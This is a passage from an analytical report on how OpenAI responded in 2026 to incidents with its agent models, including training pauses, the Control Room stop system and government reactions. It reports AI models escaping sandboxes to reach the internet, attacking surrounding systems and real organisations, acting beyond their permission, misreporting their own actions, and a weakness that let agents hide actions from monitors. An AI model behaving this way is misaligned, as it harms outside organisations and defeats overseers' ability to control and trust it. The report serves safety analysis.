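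OpenAI did not treat the outcome as proof of safety and immediately stopped running its most advanced models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one.

### Two pauses in training

Larger interruptions followed. Most of them affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and developers reward good results. The table covers the main decisions from July to November.

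| Decision | Trigger | What stopped | How long | Cost, according to OpenAI | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July restrictions | The Hugging Face attack | Research jobs that could run code or reach the internet | Varied by job | Part of the "great cost and delays" it reported in August | A check that each job was safe |
| August pause | The attack, and signs that Astra might be critically dangerous in cyberattacks | Reinforcement learning on new models meant for release, the largest planned run, and many Astra jobs | Two weeks for most training; until 28 August for the largest run | "Great cost and delays", with no figure | Stronger security, and more evidence that models behave as intended |
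| September pause | A model in training reached the internet | Training, testing and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | "A real competitive cost", with no figure | Confidence in additional safeguards |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in tests of its behaviour | The planned October release | Permanent for this version | No figure | None, but later versions may use the same base model |
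| November requirements | Lessons from the earlier incidents | Any agent research job without an approved safety argument | No end date | Slower releases | Approval of that argument |

Astra had not taken part in the attack, and its possible Critical rating would have required some of the August pause anyway. The pause was also partial. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs, partly to gather evidence about how its models behaved.

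Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that the Astra delay might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks. Anthropic had already held back the release of its Mythos models for that reason, but OpenAI was slowing development as well as release. Days earlier, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies were preparing to go public, so OpenAI had some reason to fear falling behind.

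The second pause began after 20 September, when a research model in training exploited a configuration error, gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. This time OpenAI's own monitoring caught the problem, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found several ways out, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they had used. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's conclusion that agents had no easy way to reach the internet undetected by its monitors.

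Training resumed on 1 October without internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the exercise also unexpectedly uncovered a security flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and Brotli's developers released a corrected version.

### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in late September, during the second pause, although the company said this was a separate case. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done (quoted in thezvi, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). She said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without permission, sometimes by using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

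Jain's second complaint involves a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorisation. Customers want an agent that keeps working when something goes wrong, because one that stops at every obstacle leaves them to finish the job, but some obstacles are there on purpose. OpenAI has described another model that often kept trying where earlier ones would have stopped and gone back to the user, and sometimes exceeded its limits as a result.

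In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 1,000 tasks and meets an obstacle in 100 of them. Ninety of the obstacles are ordinary faults, such as a broken link, and ten are deliberate restrictions. When the agent persists, it gets past either kind 80% of the time.

| Behaviour | Tasks completed within its permission | Restrictions broken |
|---|---|---|
| Always stops at an obstacle | 900 | 0 |
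| Always persists | 972 | 8 |
| Tells faults from restrictions correctly 95% of the time, and persists only with apparent faults | About 968 | 0.4 |

Better judgement removes most of the conflict, but at a million tasks a day, the most discerning agent would still break 400 restrictions daily. Some of those restrictions might be trivial, and others might protect a company's systems from an intruder.

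A model's judgement can also get worse from one version to the next. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model would attack the systems around it instead of doing its assigned task. OpenAI reported on 1 September that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. By the end of that month, the company had rejected Astra's successor for overstepping its authority.

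OpenAI's decision to shelve the model in 2026 is, in one respect, better evidence of caution than either pause, because the company stopped the release on test results alone, without a victim or an escape. In April 2025, by contrast, it released the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. However, Sam Altman described the 2026 decision as part of the "normal course" of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. An agent that acts without permission and misreports what it did is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, so the decision doesn't show that OpenAI would withhold a model that customers loved.

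### The requirements of 18 November

OpenAI's later rules apply before anything has gone wrong. On 28 September it proposed documentation for training runs that would ideally be a safety case as rigorous as those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that level of rigour an aspiration because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, set out safeguards for each stage from training to release. Models in training no longer have live internet access. Models used inside the company can still reach the internet, internal messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on those models' behaviour and on monitoring. It accepts that building safety cases will slow its releases.

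OpenAI also introduced a central system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of an order. Every job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety argument. The monitor that watches a model in training can trigger a stop itself. If Control Room fails, the models under its control cannot run until it works again. This rule already covered research on frontier models, and OpenAI was extending it to other research.

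This is much faster than the arrangement in August, when OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes and gave staff another 30 to rule out a false alarm. But if 700 agents each took one action every five seconds, they would still take another 4,900 actions in 35 seconds. OpenAI says it wants to cut the delay to zero.

### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the announcement.

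Anthropic's pauses were narrower than OpenAI's. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, it said that it had halted cyber tests with outside partners and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. Unlike OpenAI in September, it did not stop training all its most capable models. Anthropic may have taken less care, or it may have had less to fix. Counts of affected organisations don't show which, because they depend on how hard each company looked. OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity and informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised actions.

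ITPro attributes a wave of similar admissions to the Hugging Face attack. If that is right, one visible incident exposed others that companies might otherwise have kept private. But Anthropic's six-week delay in November suggests that companies can sometimes slow down without an incident.

### How governments reacted

Washington's most visible response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, eleven weeks after the attack. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, so nobody can sue a company for breaking it.

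The accord may still have had an effect. On 16 November OpenAI reached agreements with four outside evaluators, and it said their work supported its commitments under the accord. ITPro takes this as an admission that political pressure forced the company to act. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi thinks nobody forced OpenAI to do anything, and gives it credit for choosing credible partners.

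He also argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge, made two weeks before the accord, to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four evaluators, Apollo Research, will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Some such limits are reasonable, since the evaluators will see trade secrets and security weaknesses. But if thezvi is right, OpenAI could satisfy the accord while doing less than it had already promised.

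Other officials wanted enforceable rules. Members of Congress called for new powers, and Rep. Lieu's office promoted an article about one proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. On 9 September, OpenAI also asked for mandatory national safety requirements and promised to support state laws until Congress acted (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

In California, the attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI in November. He described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested those claims yet, but the lawsuit shows how an incident can lead officials to look for a pattern. It also resembles the response to Grok's sexualised images, when regulators first acted where they already had powers.

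### The wider risk or only the last route

Some of OpenAI's changes, such as repairing particular flaws and tightening network restrictions, mainly block the routes that its agents found. These changes are necessary, but they offer little protection against a route that nobody has found yet. OpenAI strengthened its research systems after July, but in September another model reached the internet through a different gap.

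Other changes apply whichever route a model takes. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the research jobs it considered riskiest. By August, it monitored all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This approach partly succeeded in the September incident, because the monitor worked even though the barrier failed.

Layers of protection help most when they fail for different reasons. If a barrier fails in one run out of 100 and a monitor misses one escape in 20, an escape goes unnoticed in only one run out of 2,000. But if the same weakness lets an agent get out and hide, the figure could be close to one in 100. This is a real possibility. In October the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that, in a trial review of OpenAI's internal systems, they had found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds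 of actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired every flaw that affected the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified the repairs.

The attack also exposed a gap in how companies think about release. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack, but they did not protect Hugging Face because the danger arose in a test before release. Rules that focus mainly on whether a model is safe to sell would have missed that danger, so the new attention to training and internal use is an improvement.

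None of this does much about false information, job loss or a chatbot that worsens a user's illness, and it was not meant to. But a vivid incident may draw staff and money towards the kind of harm it involved and away from other harms that are just as serious.

The total risk is also larger than one company can address. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports OpenAI's complaint that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. While OpenAI paused, its rivals could continue. According to thezvi, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. This could help with the problem more than another repair to OpenAI's network would.

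### Learning, and who decides

OpenAI seems to have learned from the attack. In July the victim announced the breach before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. In September OpenAI's own monitor raised the alarm, and the company stopped far more of its work than it had in August. About a week later it abandoned a release because of test results alone. Near-miss researchers would want people to respond to earlier and weaker signs of danger, and OpenAI came close to doing that.

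A sceptic could reply that caution was in OpenAI's interest, because outsiders were investigating it, it was short of public trust and it was preparing to sell shares. It also dismissed three safety researchers on the day training resumed, which made some people doubt that it had changed. A company may behave well for a few months after an accident and then become less careful as the memory fades. The November requirements should make that harder, but OpenAI set them itself and can change them.

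A deeper objection is that a private firm should not be making these decisions. OpenAI decided what to stop, what evidence it needed to resume, and whether it had that evidence. If it restarted too soon, much of the damage would fall on organisations like Hugging Face, which had no say. OpenAI partly agrees. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman wrote that society should decide how far AI may surpass human intelligence. But InfoCom notes that they left open how anyone would enforce such limits and what governments would do.

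The objection is much stronger for restarting than for stopping. A company can see a problem in its own systems first and halt them in seconds, and hardly anyone would want it to wait for permission. Restarting is rarely so urgent. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months and decided for themselves when it could fly again. A similar rule for AI would need officials or independent evaluators who understood the systems well enough to judge the repairs, and could do so quickly enough that companies would not be tempted to hide a minor escape. In October 2026, METR and Redwood reported that they had not verified OpenAI's repairs, three weeks after the company had resumed training its most capable models.
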